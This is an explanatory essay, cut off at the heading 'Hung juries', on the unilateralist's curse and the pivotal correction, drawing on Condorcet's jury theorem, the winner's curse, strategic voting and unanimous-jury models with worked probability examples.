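# Conditioning on being pivotal as a correction for acting alone on an optimistic judgment

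## Why do well-meaning actors go ahead too often when any one of them can act alone?

The unilateralist's curse is a problem in the theory of group decisions. It arises when each of several well-meaning actors can take a step that affects everyone, even if the others disagree, and each relies on their own estimate of whether the step is worth taking. The step then goes ahead too often, because one actor's overestimate is enough to cause it.

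Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, illustrate the problem with a climate example. Any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced states could cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each state considers this separately, and nineteen decide against it. The twentieth calculates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the average global temperature falls by almost one degree.

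Suppose twenty competent governments consider an action that any one of them can take alone, and nineteen decline. The twentieth may go ahead without being reckless or greedy. It may want exactly what the others want but read the evidence differently, and it may be right. But an outsider who knew only how the twenty had decided would probably think it was wrong. The action happens anyway, because the nineteen refusals can't prevent it.

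An *initiative* is a step under consideration, such as a publication, release or deployment, that affects everyone once anyone takes it. A *unilateralist situation* is one in which each of several actors can take the initiative whatever the others do.

Real examples are easy to find, but few combine purely good intentions with a clearly bad outcome. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, which many other people could have done but had not. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, but Austin was not acting purely out of public spirit, since he wanted the rabbits partly for hunting. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, had a better claim to public spirit. In 1979 they published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which by common estimate only four governments then knew, because they believed that nuclear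 secrecy was feeding the Cold War. The outcome of that decision is unclear, and Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to call it a mistake.

### The basic model

Bostrom and colleagues use a simple model of the problem. An initiative has a true value V, positive or negative, which nobody knows. Each of N actors forms an estimate equal to V plus an error. The errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. An actor takes the initiative if their estimate is above zero and holds back if it is below zero. Someone who follows this rule is a *naive actor*, because they act whenever their own evidence favours it. The rule would often be a perfectly good one if only one person were able to act.

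Write F(x) for the probability that an error is smaller than x. If V is negative, an actor avoids the mistake only when their error is smaller than −V, which has probability F(−V). For nothing to happen, all N actors must avoid it. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is therefore

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Bostrom and colleagues work this out for errors that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1. With five actors, the chance of action is about 50% when V is near −1, which means the initiative does about as much harm as the size of a typical error in judging it. They report that when V is held at −1, the chance of a wrong action passes 50% with four actors, though the formula gives 49.9%. With twenty actors, the number of states in the aerosol case, the chance is almost 97%.

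The table gives the chance of a wrong action at V = −1 for groups of different sizes. The last column gives that chance if the actors pooled their estimates and acted on the average.

| Number of actors | Any one can act alone | The group acts on its average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 7.9% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 0.08% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 0.0004% |

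For the same actors and estimates, errors in the average tend to cancel out as the group grows, while the highest estimate tends to move further above the true value. If errors are normally distributed, the largest of five is about 1.2 standard deviations on average, and the largest of twenty is about 1.9. When any one actor can act alone, the highest estimate determines whether the action happens. The earlier working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) proves that the chance of a wrong action approaches certainty as actors join, unless errors have a maximum size and the action's true value, V, is so negative that no error could make it look worthwhile.

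A naive group almost never misses an initiative with positive value. If V is +1, a lone actor wrongly holds back about 16% of the time, but a group of five misses the opportunity only if all five hold back, which happens about once in ten thousand cases. Any correction that makes the members more cautious will give up some of this advantage, so its benefits have to outweigh that loss.

Every actor in the model cares only about the common good and judges without bias, and each one taken alone would misjudge an initiative of value −1 less than one time in six. Selfish motives or a general leaning towards optimism would lead to more bad decisions, but the curse arises without either. A scientific field could therefore screen its members for good character, train them out of wishful thinking, and still have the problem. A general leaning towards pessimism could offset the curse, though Bostrom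 and colleagues suspect that such cases are rare. Even then, the risk grows with the number of actors as long as large enough errors remain possible.

The model also works in reverse. When any one actor can block an initiative, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto, the actor with the most pessimistic estimate decides the outcome and too little gets done. The curse is worst when an initiative is irreversible, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that it also affects reversible ones, since somebody has to spend resources on undoing the mistake and may notice it late.

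### Signals, odds and strategies

Most of the theory behind the correction uses a simpler kind of evidence than an estimate on a scale. Each actor receives a *private signal*, evidence that the others do not have, which points either for or against the initiative. The signal's *accuracy*, p, is the probability that it points the right way. With p = 0.75, a harmful initiative produces an unfavourable signal 75% of the time and a misleading, favourable one 25% of the time. The curse is much the same with these signals. If five naive actors receive them, at least one will take a harmful initiative 76% of the time.

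Signals are easiest to combine as odds. Suppose an initiative is as likely to be good as bad before anyone evaluates it, so the odds that it is good are 1 to 1. A favourable signal multiplies those odds by p/(1 − p), which is 3 when p is 0.75, and an unfavourable signal divides them by the same number. One favourable signal therefore gives odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. If the person who received it then learned that two other people had received unfavourable signals, the odds would fall to 1 to 1 and then to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. This arithmetic holds only if the signals err independently, so two people who relied on the same faulty report count as one signal.

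Other people's signals matter to an actor only so far as everyone is trying to judge the same thing. Auction theorists distinguish *private values* from *common values*, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), written for the economics prize that went to Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, gives an example of each. Bidders at a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity have private values, because what the dinner is worth to each of them is a matter of taste, and a bidder learns nothing about it from the other bids. Dealers bidding for a raw diamond have common values, because they all care about what the cut stones will sell for, which is the same for any of them, so each could improve their own estimate by seeing the others'. The model of the curse assumes common values: the twenty states would agree about the aerosols if they all knew the facts.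 If some of them are cold countries that would welcome a warmer world, they may still disagree when they know all the facts, and then a refusal is partly evidence about risk and partly a statement of preference.

In game theory, an *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, gives the equivalent test that each player would keep their strategy even after learning everyone else's. A player with a *mixed strategy* chooses between actions at random with fixed probabilities. Rock, paper, scissors has an equilibrium only in mixed strategies. A player who always chooses rock will lose to paper, but if both players choose each option at random one time in three, neither can do better by changing. Randomising can also help people who are on the same side. Bostrom and colleagues note that when favourable signals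 are right 75% of the time, a group of well-meaning actors does better if each acts on a favourable signal only some of the time.

### Condorcet's jurors and the winner's curse

The correction draws on two older ideas. One is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. A group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and the voters err independently. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right the larger the group (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows without limit.

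1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet’s Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) works through an example with three jurors who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than one juror. With 101 such jurors, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the idea that a real crowd could become infallible this way, because real voters share evidence and habits of thought and so tend to be wrong together. It finds the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable much easier to defend.

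In its classic use, Condorcet's jury theorem assumes *sincere voting*, in which each juror votes for whichever option looks best on their own evidence. Each vote then reflects one juror's evidence, and counting the votes combines it. If voters are each right only 60% of the time, nineteen sincere votes against an initiative and one in favour would turn even odds into odds of almost 1,500 to 1 against. The twentieth state in the aerosol case acts as if no such evidence existed. It may never have seen any, because nobody counts votes in a unilateralist situation, so the actors don't benefit from one another's evidence as jurors do.

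Auction theory shows how to make use of other people's evidence before seeing it. In 1971 three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, argued that oil companies were earning poor returns on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico because of how auctions select winners. Thaler explains the reasoning. The oil under a tract is worth about the same to every company. Each company's experts estimate its value, and they are right on average, but some guess far too high and others far too low. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner is likely to be a company whose experts guessed too high, a problem known as the *winner's curse*.

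The number of bidders matters here just as the number of actors does in the aerosol case. If estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $10 million, the higher of two estimates will be too high by $5.6 million on average, and the highest of twenty by nearly $19 million. Thaler quotes the engineers as saying that a company that feels fine about beating two or three rivals should feel "ill" if it wins against 50.

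A bidder can avoid the winner's curse by planning for it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) gives an example with two bidders. Before the auction, a bidder's best estimate of the tract's value is whatever their own experts report. If the bidder wins, they can infer that the other bidder's estimate was lower, so they should expect the tract to be worth less than their own experts reported. Because they pay only if they win, they can make this correction in advance by supposing that they have won, estimating what the tract would be worth in that case, and bidding below that figure. Economists call this *bid shading*, and Wilson worked out in the 1960s how much of it the best strategy requires. Real bidders may not shade their bids enough.

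### The pivotal correction

Bostrom and colleagues argue that the twentieth state's predicament has the same structure as a bidder's, even though the state wants to do good rather than make a profit, and that the bidder's remedy applies to the state too. The actors could sometimes all talk to each other instead, but they may not know who the others are. And when the initiative is to disclose dangerous information, explaining the question to the others may already disclose it.

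An actor is *pivotal* when their own choice changes the outcome. In a unilateralist situation, this happens only when nobody else acts. If some other state is going to release the aerosols anyway, the temperature will fall whatever the twentieth state decides, so it can safely ignore that possibility. It should judge the release as if the other nineteen had all held back, work out what that implies about the risks, and go ahead only if the release still looks worthwhile once it has added this to its own evidence. This is the *pivotal correction*. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the same reasoning for a scientist deciding whether to publish: if nobody else would publish, the others must think it a bad idea, and since they are as sensible as I am, I have probably missed something.

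The state can reason this way without hearing from the other nineteen, even if one of them is about to act. But it needs some idea of how many others could have acted and how good their evidence was, because nineteen refusals by governments that studied the question carefully are far stronger evidence against acting than one refusal by a government that barely studied it.

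## Why would a rational voter discount their own evidence?

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that jurors vote sincerely. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that sincere voting by everyone need not be an equilibrium, even when everyone wants the right verdict. A voter who expects the others to be sincere can sometimes improve the group's chances of reaching that verdict by voting against their own evidence.

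### Why only the pivotal case counts

Suppose three people choose between options A and B by majority vote. One option is better for all of them, and beforehand A and B are equally likely to be the better one. Each voter receives a private signal, "a" or "b". Unlike in the earlier examples, the signal's accuracy depends on which option is better. If A is better, a signal is right 90% of the time, but if B is better, it is right only 60% of the time. Many real tests are lopsided like this. For example, A might be approving a new drug and B rejecting it, where safe drugs pass a trial 90% of the time but harmful ones fail only 60%.

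One of the three, Ann, sees an "a". That signal appears 90% of the time if A is better and 40% of the time if B is better, so the odds that A is better are 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. If Ann is sincere, she votes for A. We can check whether this is her best vote by assuming the other two vote sincerely and considering every way they might vote.

| How the other two vote | Chance of this | Result if Ann votes A | Result if Ann votes B | Chance that A is better |
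|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both for A | 61% | A | A | 92% |
| One each way | 27% | A | B | 46% |
| Both for B | 12% | B | B | 6% |

When the other two agree, the result is the same whichever way Ann votes, so those two rows don't affect her choice. Her vote matters only in the middle row, where the others split and A is the better option only 46% of the time, so she should vote for B. The group is then right 81.9% of the time, compared with 79.6% if she votes for A.

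Ann's original 69% is the correct average of the last column, weighted by how likely each row is. It would be the right number for a bet on which option is better, but she is choosing how to vote, and her vote changes the result in only one of the three rows.

One vote each way counts against A because the two signals differ in strength. A "b" is six times as likely if B is better (60% against 10%), while an "a" is only 2.25 times as likely if A is better. Two "a" signals and one "b" therefore give odds that A is better of 2.25 × 2.25 ÷ 6, or about 0.84 to 1, which is the 46% in the table. In the drug example, one failed trial outweighs two passes because safe drugs rarely fail.

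Laslier and Weibull (2006), in *Commitee decisions*, derive the comparison for a committee of any size. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the gain in the chance of a right decision from voting for A instead of B is

P(pivotal) × [P(A is better, if pivotal) − P(B is better, if pivotal)]

where every probability takes the voter's own signal into account. For Ann this is 0.272 × (0.458 − 0.542), or a loss of 2.3 percentage points. The first factor affects only the size of the gain or loss. In a large electorate it may be one in a million, which makes the choice less important, but the better vote is still the better vote.

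The correction depends on the voting rule. Suppose the three voters put their ballots in a hat and draw one to decide the result, a kind of rule Laslier and Weibull also consider. Ann's ballot now has a one in three chance of deciding the result, however the others vote. If it is drawn, she learns nothing about their signals, so the odds on A stay at 69% and she should vote sincerely. Under majority rule, her vote decides the result only when the other two disagree, and their disagreement is evidence about their signals.

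### When sincere voting survives

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a juror on a panel of nine who believes the defendant is guilty. The juror reasons that their vote matters only if the other eight split four to four, in which case four competent colleagues must believe in innocence, and so votes to acquit. This reasoning is incomplete, because the other four colleagues must believe in guilt. If signals are equally accurate whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, the evidence from the two groups cancels out, and the juror is left with their own. Under majority rule with an odd number of voters, equal accuracy makes sincere voting an equilibrium, as long as each voter would also follow their own signal if deciding alone.

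When the accuracies differ, the size of the group matters. In Ann's example, each pair of opposing votes multiplies the odds on A by 0.375. If there were eleven voters and the other ten split evenly, Ann should think A has less than a 2% chance of being better. A smaller difference in accuracy has this effect only in a larger group. If signals were right 62% of the time in one case and 60% in the other, sincere voting would remain an equilibrium with 47 voters but not with 49. Laslier and Weibull, generalising a theorem of Austen-Smith and Banks, prove that under majority rule any difference rules out a sincere equilibrium once the group is large enough.

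Another way to preserve sincere voting is to change the rule. When all voters have the same preferences and the same initial beliefs, Austen-Smith and Banks found that sincere voting is an equilibrium exactly when the voting rule is the best one for combining the group's signals. Majority rule is the wrong rule for Ann's group because one "b" outweighs two "a" signals, so the group should choose A only if all three voters have seen an "a". Ann's vote for B under majority rule partly makes up for this. If the rule required three votes for A, each voter could safely vote sincerely, and the group would be right 83% of the time instead of 81%. Requiring unanimity when the signals don't justify it causes other problems.

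A unilateralist situation has an extreme rule, since one decision in favour is enough for the action to go ahead. That rule would suit the evidence only if one favourable signal outweighed unfavourable signals from everyone else, of which there would be nineteen in the aerosol case.

Uncertainty about other voters can also make sincere voting rational. In *Sincere Voting in Large Elections* (Acharya and Meirowitz, 2014), an unknown share of the voters don't care about the result, so their votes carry no information. If nearly everyone else votes on good evidence, a tie in a large electorate is very unlikely, and the most likely explanation for one is that an unusual number of voters were indifferent. The tie is then only weak evidence about which option is better, so a voter again has reason to rely on their own signal. Acharya and Meirowitz prove that sincere equilibria are common across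 the situations they model, although the indifferent voters have to divide their votes in just the right proportions. The twentieth state might similarly be unsure whether the other nineteen had studied the aerosols at all.

People may also dislike voting against their own opinion. Laslier and Weibull show that even a very slight dislike makes sincere voting an equilibrium in a sufficiently large committee, because each member is so unlikely to be pivotal that voting insincerely gains them almost nothing. This is a good reason to doubt that millions of citizens vote strategically. The argument is much weaker for a government that has a real chance of being the only one to act, because its choice is more likely to be pivotal.

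Finally, voters can discount their evidence by abstaining rather than voting against it. In *Voluntary Voting*, Krishna and Morgan (2009) study a group much like Ann's, but with a random number of voters who are free to abstain. Every equilibrium is then sincere, meaning that anyone who votes follows their own signal. People with the weaker signal vote less often. If the others who saw an "a" often stay at home, Ann may be pivotal because few people voted rather than because somebody saw a "b". Her "a" is then a good enough reason to vote for A again.

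### The swing voter's curse

In the 1994 Illinois elections, about 3.1 million people voted for governor, but only 2.1 million voted on a proposed amendment to the state constitution. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, suggest that some voters abstain because they want better-informed people to decide. The effort of going to the polls can't explain why nearly a million people left the amendment question blank, since they were already there. Fatigue from a long ballot can't explain it either, since Illinois prints constitutional proposals first.

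Their opening example has two candidates, the status quo and an alternative. Everyone prefers the alternative if it would be cheap to carry out and the status quo if it would be expensive. At least one voter knows the cost, but nobody knows how many do. The uninformed voters know only that there is a 90% chance the cost is high. Voting is free.

Suppose all the uninformed voters are 90% sure that the status quo is the better candidate and vote for it. If the cost is high, the informed voters join them and the status quo wins unanimously. One uninformed vote can make a difference only if somebody has voted for the alternative, which happens only if the cost is low. An uninformed voter who is pivotal can therefore be certain that the alternative is better, and should vote for it.

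But the uninformed voters can't all follow this advice. If they all voted for the alternative, the only votes against it would come from informed voters who knew that the cost was high. Each uninformed voter would then want to switch back to the status quo.

If the other uninformed voters abstain, the informed voters decide the election and always choose correctly. One uninformed vote can then change the result only if there is exactly one informed voter and the two disagree, which produces a tie settled by a coin toss. Suppose there is only one informed voter, and an uninformed voter supports the status quo. There is a 10% chance that the status quo is the wrong candidate, and then a 50% chance that the coin toss elects it. The vote raises the risk of a bad outcome from zero to 5% and can't improve the result. An uninformed voter is therefore strictly better off abstaining, even though voting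 is no burden and one candidate looks far better than the other. Feddersen and Pesendorfer call this the *swing voter's curse*.

A vote for a candidate changes the outcome only if that candidate would otherwise be tied or one vote behind. Because informed voters support the better candidate, the worse one is more likely to be one vote behind. An uninformed vote is therefore more likely to change the outcome in favor of the worse candidate than the better one, so a voter who is indifferent between voting for one candidate and voting for the other should abstain.

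Real electorates also contain *partisans*, who support the same candidate whatever the facts. Partisans have private values, while the other voters, the *independents*, have common values. When there are partisans, uninformed independents do poorly if they all abstain. Feddersen and Pesendorfer illustrate this with an electorate in which 36% of voters are partisans of one candidate, here called Red, 28% are partisans of the other, Blue, and 36% are independents. One in ten independents is informed, which is 3.6% of the electorate.

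If every uninformed independent abstained, Red would win even when Blue was better, by 36% to 31.6%, and the informed voters would have no influence. If every uninformed independent voted for Blue, Blue would always win. In equilibrium, about a quarter of them vote for Blue, just enough to cancel Red's eight-point advantage among partisans, and the rest, about 24% of the electorate, abstain. The informed 3.6% then decide the election.

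Nobody has to organise this division of labour. If too few uninformed independents voted for Blue, Blue could draw level only with the help of the informed voters, so a close race would suggest that Blue was better, and more of the uninformed would want to vote for Blue. If too many voted for Blue, a close race would suggest that Red was better. The balancing point is the only one where a close race favours neither candidate strongly enough to draw all the uninformed independents to one side. They use a mixed strategy, each voting for Blue with a probability of about 25% and otherwise abstaining.

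In a large electorate, this division hardly depends on which candidate the uninformed voters initially thought was better. They help Blue because Blue has fewer partisans, even if they think Red is probably better. If the gap between the two groups of partisans is larger than the number of uninformed independents, all of those independents vote for the side with fewer partisans. As long as the partisans of one side don't outnumber everybody else, a large electorate almost always elects the candidate it would have chosen if everyone had known the facts.

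The 24% abstention rate resembles real behaviour, but Feddersen and Pesendorfer offer it as an illustration. They chose the share of informed voters to produce a 5% margin of victory, and people can skip a ballot question for many other reasons. Laboratory experiments can test the theory more directly.

### Degrees of expertise

When a model divides people into the informed and the ignorant, abstention seems easy to explain because those who abstain have nothing to contribute. *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray 2013) instead gives every citizen an opinion and a level of expertise, which is the probability that the opinion is right. Expertise ranges from 50%, no better than a coin toss, to 100%. Citizens know their own expertise and how expertise is distributed in the population, and they all want the better policy to win.

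Some citizens still abstain. Since votes are right more often than wrong, the better policy is more likely to be one vote ahead than one vote behind, so a mistaken vote is more likely than a correct one to change the result. A citizen should vote only if they are confident enough to make up for this. In equilibrium, citizens whose confidence is above a threshold vote for the policy they favour, and the rest abstain.

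McMurray shows that if expertise is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the threshold rises only to about 71% as the electorate grows, and 59% of citizens vote. One might expect the threshold to approach 100%, since in a country of millions, even someone who is right 90% of the time has a huge number of better-informed fellow citizens and might leave the decision to them.

The 71% threshold comes from comparing the chance of casting a pivotal vote that is correct with the chance of casting one that is mistaken. Citizens above the threshold are right about 85% of the time on average, so they cast 5.8 correct votes for every mistaken one. In a large election, the square root of that ratio, about 2.4, is how many times more likely a mistaken vote is to be pivotal than a correct one. Voting is therefore worthwhile only for someone whose odds of being right are at least 2.4 to 1, or 71%. The average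 citizen in this example is right 75% of the time, so even some citizens with below-average expertise should vote.

Moderately informed voters improve the result even when many others know more, because a large number of fairly good opinions can be more reliable than a small number of excellent ones. Condorcet's majority is better than one juror for the same reason. McMurray proves that the equilibrium level of participation is also the best one for the group. Compulsory voting would make decisions worse because choosing to vote is a sign of expertise, and that information is lost when everyone has to vote.

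Who votes depends on how expertise is distributed. If everyone is equally well informed, as in Condorcet's original model, nobody should abstain. If some people know everything and the rest nothing, only the first group votes, as in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model without partisans. The example with evenly spread expertise also predicts that the better policy will win by about 70 percentage points, far more than is typical of public elections. McMurray gets a more realistic margin of 1 point by supposing that even the best-informed citizens are right only 51% of the time. Turnout is then 56%, so the prediction that roughly half the electorate votes changes much less than the predicted margin.

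A citizen who abstains from an election leaves the decision to the people who know most, but an actor who holds back from an initiative in a unilateralist situation leaves it to whoever is most willing to act.

### Why the jury theorem survives

Strategic voting could still be bad for groups. If all three voters in the original example reasoned as Ann did, they would all vote for B whatever they had seen, and the group would be right only half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reasoning undermines itself when everyone adopts it. Ann's conclusion depended on the assumption that the others' votes reflected their signals, and if the others always vote for B, she can learn nothing from their votes.

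Three votes for B are still an equilibrium, though a useless one, because no single voter can change the result by switching. Laslier and Weibull note that voting games have many such equilibria. Voters can therefore be in equilibrium without using their information well.

McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, showed that when voters have common values, there is also always a good equilibrium. The proof starts with the combination of strategies, mixed ones included, that gives the group the best chance of being right. If one voter could gain by changing strategy while the others kept theirs, everyone would gain, because all the voters want the same thing. The new combination would then be better than the best one, which is impossible. So no voter can gain by changing, and the best combination is an equilibrium.

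Sincere voting is one of the combinations of strategies voters could use, so the best equilibrium is at least as good as sincere voting. If a large group of sincere voters would almost certainly be right, strategic voters would also almost certainly be right in the best equilibrium. Condorcet's conclusion therefore still holds in that equilibrium, even though his assumption that people vote sincerely does not.

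In Ann's group, the best combination under majority rule has one member always vote for B and the other two vote sincerely. The group then chooses A only if both sincere voters have seen an "a", and it is right 82.5% of the time, compared with 81% if all three are sincere. No member has a reason to vote differently. The member who always votes for B is pivotal only when the other two disagree, which is when B is the better choice. Each sincere voter is pivotal only when the other sincere voter has seen an "a", and in that case they should follow their own signal.

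The arrangement works only if the three know which of them will ignore their evidence. When they can't talk and have to use the same strategy, they do best if anyone who sees an "a" votes for A about 98% of the time and for B otherwise. This is also an equilibrium, but the group is right only 81.05% of the time, so almost all of the improvement over sincere voting is lost. McLennan's argument guarantees that a best equilibrium exists, but it doesn't show voters how to find it together. It also doesn't apply to people with private values, since one person's gain may then be another's loss.

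Even in the best equilibrium, the decision rule limits how well a group can do. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2026), in *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*, analyse groups whose members all follow the same strategy and receive signals of varying strength. If going ahead needs k votes, the outcome depends on the k-th most favourable signal, and the group decides as the person holding that signal would after making the pivotal correction. Large groups almost always decide correctly when the number of votes needed to go ahead and the number needed to stop both grow with the group. When one vote is enough to go ahead, the outcome depends on the most favourable signal, so a large group is almost always right only if favourable signals can be strong enough to overcome any amount of doubt.

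## What goes wrong when a verdict must be unanimous?

Requiring every juror's vote to convict is the voting rule closest to a unilateralist situation. One vote to acquit settles the verdict whatever the other jurors think, just as one actor can make an initiative go ahead. Voting to convict corresponds to holding back, since it has an effect only if everyone else does the same.

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that, in a model where jurors vote strategically, a unanimous jury can convict more innocent defendants and acquit more guilty ones than a jury that needs only a majority. Strategic voting can therefore undo the protection of innocent defendants, which is the usual reason for requiring unanimity even if more guilty ones go free.

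The defendant in the model is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each of n jurors receives a private signal of accuracy p, and they all vote once, in secret, without discussion. The jury convicts if all n vote to convict and otherwise acquits. The jurors agree that conviction is right when the probability of guilt is above some level q. A q of 0.5 means that a wrongful conviction is as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and a q of 0.9 means that it is nine times as bad.

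Twelve sincere jurors with 80% accuracy would convict an innocent defendant once in 244 million trials. They would also acquit 93% of guilty defendants, because a single misleading signal blocks a conviction.

### Why a doubtful juror votes to convict

Suppose one of these twelve jurors receives an innocent signal. If anyone else votes to acquit, the defendant goes free whatever this juror does, so the juror is pivotal only if the other eleven all vote to convict. If those eleven vote sincerely, they all received guilty signals. Each guilty signal multiplies the odds of guilt by 4, and the juror's own signal divides them by 4, so the odds are 4^10 to 1, or about a million to one. The juror should therefore vote to convict, which means sincere voting is not an equilibrium.

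A juror's vote is decisive under majority rule when the other votes cancel out, but under a unanimity rule it is decisive only when the other votes all agree, which leaves the juror's own evidence heavily outnumbered. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007), Feddersen describes such a juror as delegating the decision to the group.

But the jurors can't all delegate, because their votes would then carry no information and a juror with an innocent signal would want to acquit. Ann's whole group couldn't ignore its signals for the same reason. When all the jurors follow the same strategy, the equilibrium lies between these extremes.

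### The indifference condition

In that equilibrium, jurors with guilty signals always vote to convict, and those with innocent signals use a mixed strategy, voting to convict with probability s. The chance that any given juror votes to convict is then

G = p + (1 − p)s if the defendant is guilty

I = (1 − p) + ps if the defendant is innocent

People will randomise only if they expect to do equally well either way, since otherwise they would always choose the better option. A juror with an innocent signal who supposes that the other n − 1 have voted to convict must therefore find the odds of guilt exactly at the level where conviction becomes right:

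[(1 − p)/p] × (G/I)^(n−1) = q/(1 − q)

The first factor is the juror's own signal, and the second is the evidence from the other votes. If r stands for (1 − q)(1 − p)/(qp), the condition becomes I/G = r^(1/(n−1)). Calling that ratio x and solving for s gives

s = [xp − (1 − p)] / [p − x(1 − p)]

The jury convicts an innocent defendant with probability I^n and acquits a guilty one with probability 1 − G^n. The table shows the results when p is 0.75 and q is 0.5, with the results of sincere voting for comparison.

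| Jurors | Chance of voting to convict on an innocent signal | Wrongful conviction | Wrongful acquittal | Wrongful conviction if sincere | Wrongful acquittal if sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 10.8% | 43.7% | 1.6% | 57.8% |
| 5 | 57% | 14.4% | 43.3% | 0.1% | 76.3% |
| 12 | 82% | 17.3% | 42.7% | under 0.0001% | 96.8% |
| 15 | 85% | 17.7% | 42.6% | under 0.0001% | 98.7% |
| No limit | near 100% | 19.2% | 42.3% | near 0% | near 100% |

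As the jury grows, each juror becomes more willing to ignore an innocent signal, but there are also more jurors who might act on one. These effects balance, so the error rates approach fixed levels above zero. The wrongful conviction rate approaches r^(p/(2p−1)), and the wrongful acquittal rate approaches 1 − r^((1−p)/(2p−1)). With r = 1/3, these are the 19% and 42% in the last row.

A unanimous jury of twelve is wrong 30% of the time on average, while one juror deciding alone, with far less evidence, would be wrong 25% of the time. Even when a very large jury convicts, the odds of guilt are only 3 to 1, the same as after a single guilty signal.

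Still, the pivotal correction makes these jurors more accurate. Twelve sincere jurors would be wrong 48% of the time, mostly because they would acquit nearly everyone. The correction recovers some of what is lost by requiring unanimity, but it can't give the jurors the information that a count of their signals would.

Requiring unanimity can lead to more wrongful acquittals than other rules do, and also to more wrongful convictions, which it is supposed to prevent. In another of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's examples, there are twelve jurors, p is 0.8 and q is 0.9. If seven votes are enough to convict, the jury convicts 0.4% of innocent defendants and acquits 1.9% of guilty ones. If all twelve are needed, the formulas above give 0.7% and 65%.

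The jurors could also do better under unanimity with different strategies. In the table's example, eleven of the twelve could always vote to convict, leaving the decision to the twelfth, who votes according to their own signal. This is also an equilibrium, and the jury is then wrong only 25% of the time. Di Tillio and colleagues report in a companion paper that Feddersen and Pesendorfer's bad outcome depends on unstable equilibria, which small departures can upset. That is a reason to doubt that experienced groups would stay in them. But, as in Ann's group, the better arrangement works only if everyone knows who decides.

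### When evidence comes in degrees

A juror's impression of a trial usually falls somewhere between "guilty" and "innocent". Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, replaced the two signals with a scale on which a higher signal is never weaker evidence of guilt than a lower one. Jurors then have no need to randomise. In equilibrium, each votes to convict if their signal is above a cutoff, and the cutoff is lower when a conviction requires more votes. Under unanimity, jurors with moderate doubts vote to convict, and only those with the strongest doubts vote to acquit.

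But the errors can persist. In one of Duggan and Martinelli's examples, signals follow an exponential distribution, in which higher values are increasingly rare. Suppose the average signal is twice as high for guilty defendants as for innocent ones, and the two mistakes are equally bad. A jury that must be unanimous to convict then convicts 25% of innocent defendants and acquits 50% of guilty ones, whatever its size. Doubling the number of jurors halves the signal level above which each votes to convict, which exactly cancels the benefit of the extra evidence.

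In this example, evidence of guilt can be arbitrarily strong, but evidence of innocence never favours innocence by more than 2 to 1. The limit on evidence of innocence is the one that matters, because a unanimous jury acquits when the juror with the lowest signal votes to acquit. Duggan and Martinelli prove that, when a measure of the signals' relative strength is bounded, errors persist in large unanimous juries but vanish under any rule that requires a fixed share of the votes short of unanimity. Di Tillio and colleagues' condition for large groups in which one vote is decisive also applies here, so the errors vanish only if signals of innocence can be arbitrarily strong.

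Suppose, for example, that the only evidence is an alibi that proves innocence, and each juror has a 10% chance of noticing it if the defendant is innocent. Anyone who notices it votes to acquit, and everyone else votes to convict. A jury of twelve would convict 28% of innocent defendants, but a jury of fifty would convict only 0.5%, and neither jury would ever acquit a guilty defendant. For someone who can act alone, the equivalent of the alibi would be near-proof that the initiative is safe.

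Lopsided evidence can help even if no signal is conclusive. According to *Conservativeness in jury decision-making* (2022), sincere voting can become rational again if the evidence leans towards guilt enough to offset the rule's lean towards acquittal. Suppose 99% of signals point to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and 80% do when the defendant is innocent. An innocent signal is then rare, but it favours innocence by 20 to 1. With twelve jurors and a q of 0.5, sincere voting is an equilibrium, and the jury convicts 7% of innocent defendants and acquits 11% of guilty ones.

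Duggan and Martinelli also show that in the exponential example, if guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, a convicted defendant is more likely to be innocent under unanimity than under any rule requiring fewer votes. They show the same for two signals of equal accuracy when the alternative is a supermajority rule.

### Hung juries

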